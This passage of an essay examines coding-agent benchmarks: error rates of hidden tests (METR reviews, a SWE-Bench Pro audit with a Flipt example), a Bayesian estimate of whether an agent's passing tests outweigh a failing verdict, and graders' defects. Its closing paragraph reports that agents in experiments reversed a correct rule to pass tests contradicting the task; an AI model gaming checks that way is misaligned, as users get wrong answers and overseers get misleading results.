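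Each patch had only one reviewer, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch. The 68% may partly reflect changes in the projects' standards since they accepted the human patches. Many of the disagreements also seem to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

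METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the hidden tests. The tests had rejected an acceptable patch on only one issue (4%). That is lower than the 23% of tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, but with only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 18%. The two figures also measure different things, since a task can have an overly strict test even if the patch that failed it was wrong, and a maintainer may reject a working patch because of its style.

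### When the agent's test and the verdict disagree

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks carried out with Claude, describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose hidden test rejects correct code. In the task, a rule in Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, checks that a value is not in a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return "true", but the hidden test requires "false" because the project had copied the opposite rule by mistake and corrected it only later. An agent that wrote the rule correctly and tested it on this list would pass its own test and fail the hidden one.

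Anyone who can read both tests can settle this dispute from the description. An agent usually learns only that the verdict was "fail", and has to work from error rates. Take the running example, where 70% of the agent's programs are correct and its tests pass 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose the hidden tests reject 10% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones, and that the two sets of tests err independently. The odds that a program is correct, after passing the agent's tests and failing the hidden ones, are

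$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.31$$

which is a probability of 57%. In 1,000 programs, the hidden tests would reject 63 correct programs and 48 wrong ones that the agent's tests had passed. Without the middle factor, which is the evidence from the agent's tests, the chance that a rejection is mistaken is only 23%.

The agent's pass is evidence against the verdict whenever its tests pass correct programs more often than wrong ones. It outweighs the verdict only if the whole product is above 1, which depends on all three factors:

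| Situation | Chance the rejection is mistaken, ignoring the agent's tests | Chance after the agent's tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 23% | 57% |
| Harder bugs: 30% of programs are correct | 5% | 19% |
| Agent's tests pass 60% of wrong programs | 23% | 30% |
| Agent's tests pass 77% of correct and 70% of wrong programs | 23% | 24% |
| Hidden tests reject only 1% of correct programs | 3% | 12% |

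The fourth row uses the rates measured for agents that built features in stages. Those tests are so weak that passing them is almost no evidence against the verdict. The third row is probably too favourable to the agent, because the hidden tests are likely to catch more than 80% of the misreadings that the agent's own tests share.

Agreement among several agents can be stronger evidence against a verdict. Liu, Dai and colleagues logged 28 defects in their own hidden graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. Three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which used a scaling factor that the specification never defined. In another case, four programs agreed on an area, but the reference was right. The program that generated the reference repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, and the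 grading program did not. Such agreement is a good reason to investigate the grader, but not proof that it is wrong.

At 57%, neither keeping nor discarding the program is safe. With the figures used earlier, keeping it has an expected loss equal to 4.3 verdicts, and discarding it has an expected loss of 2.3. A further review by someone who can settle the matter is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than 2.3 verdicts.

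The agent can make that review easier by reporting the conflict. For Flipt, it would give the input, the result its own test expects, and the sentence in the description that supports this result, and say that the external verdict was a failure. It should not call the work verified, since even in the running example 43% of such programs are wrong. It also should not reverse the rule to get a pass, as agents did in the experiments with tests that contradict the task, because users would then get the wrong answer. Nobody reads such a report in a benchmark, so it does not improve the agent's score.
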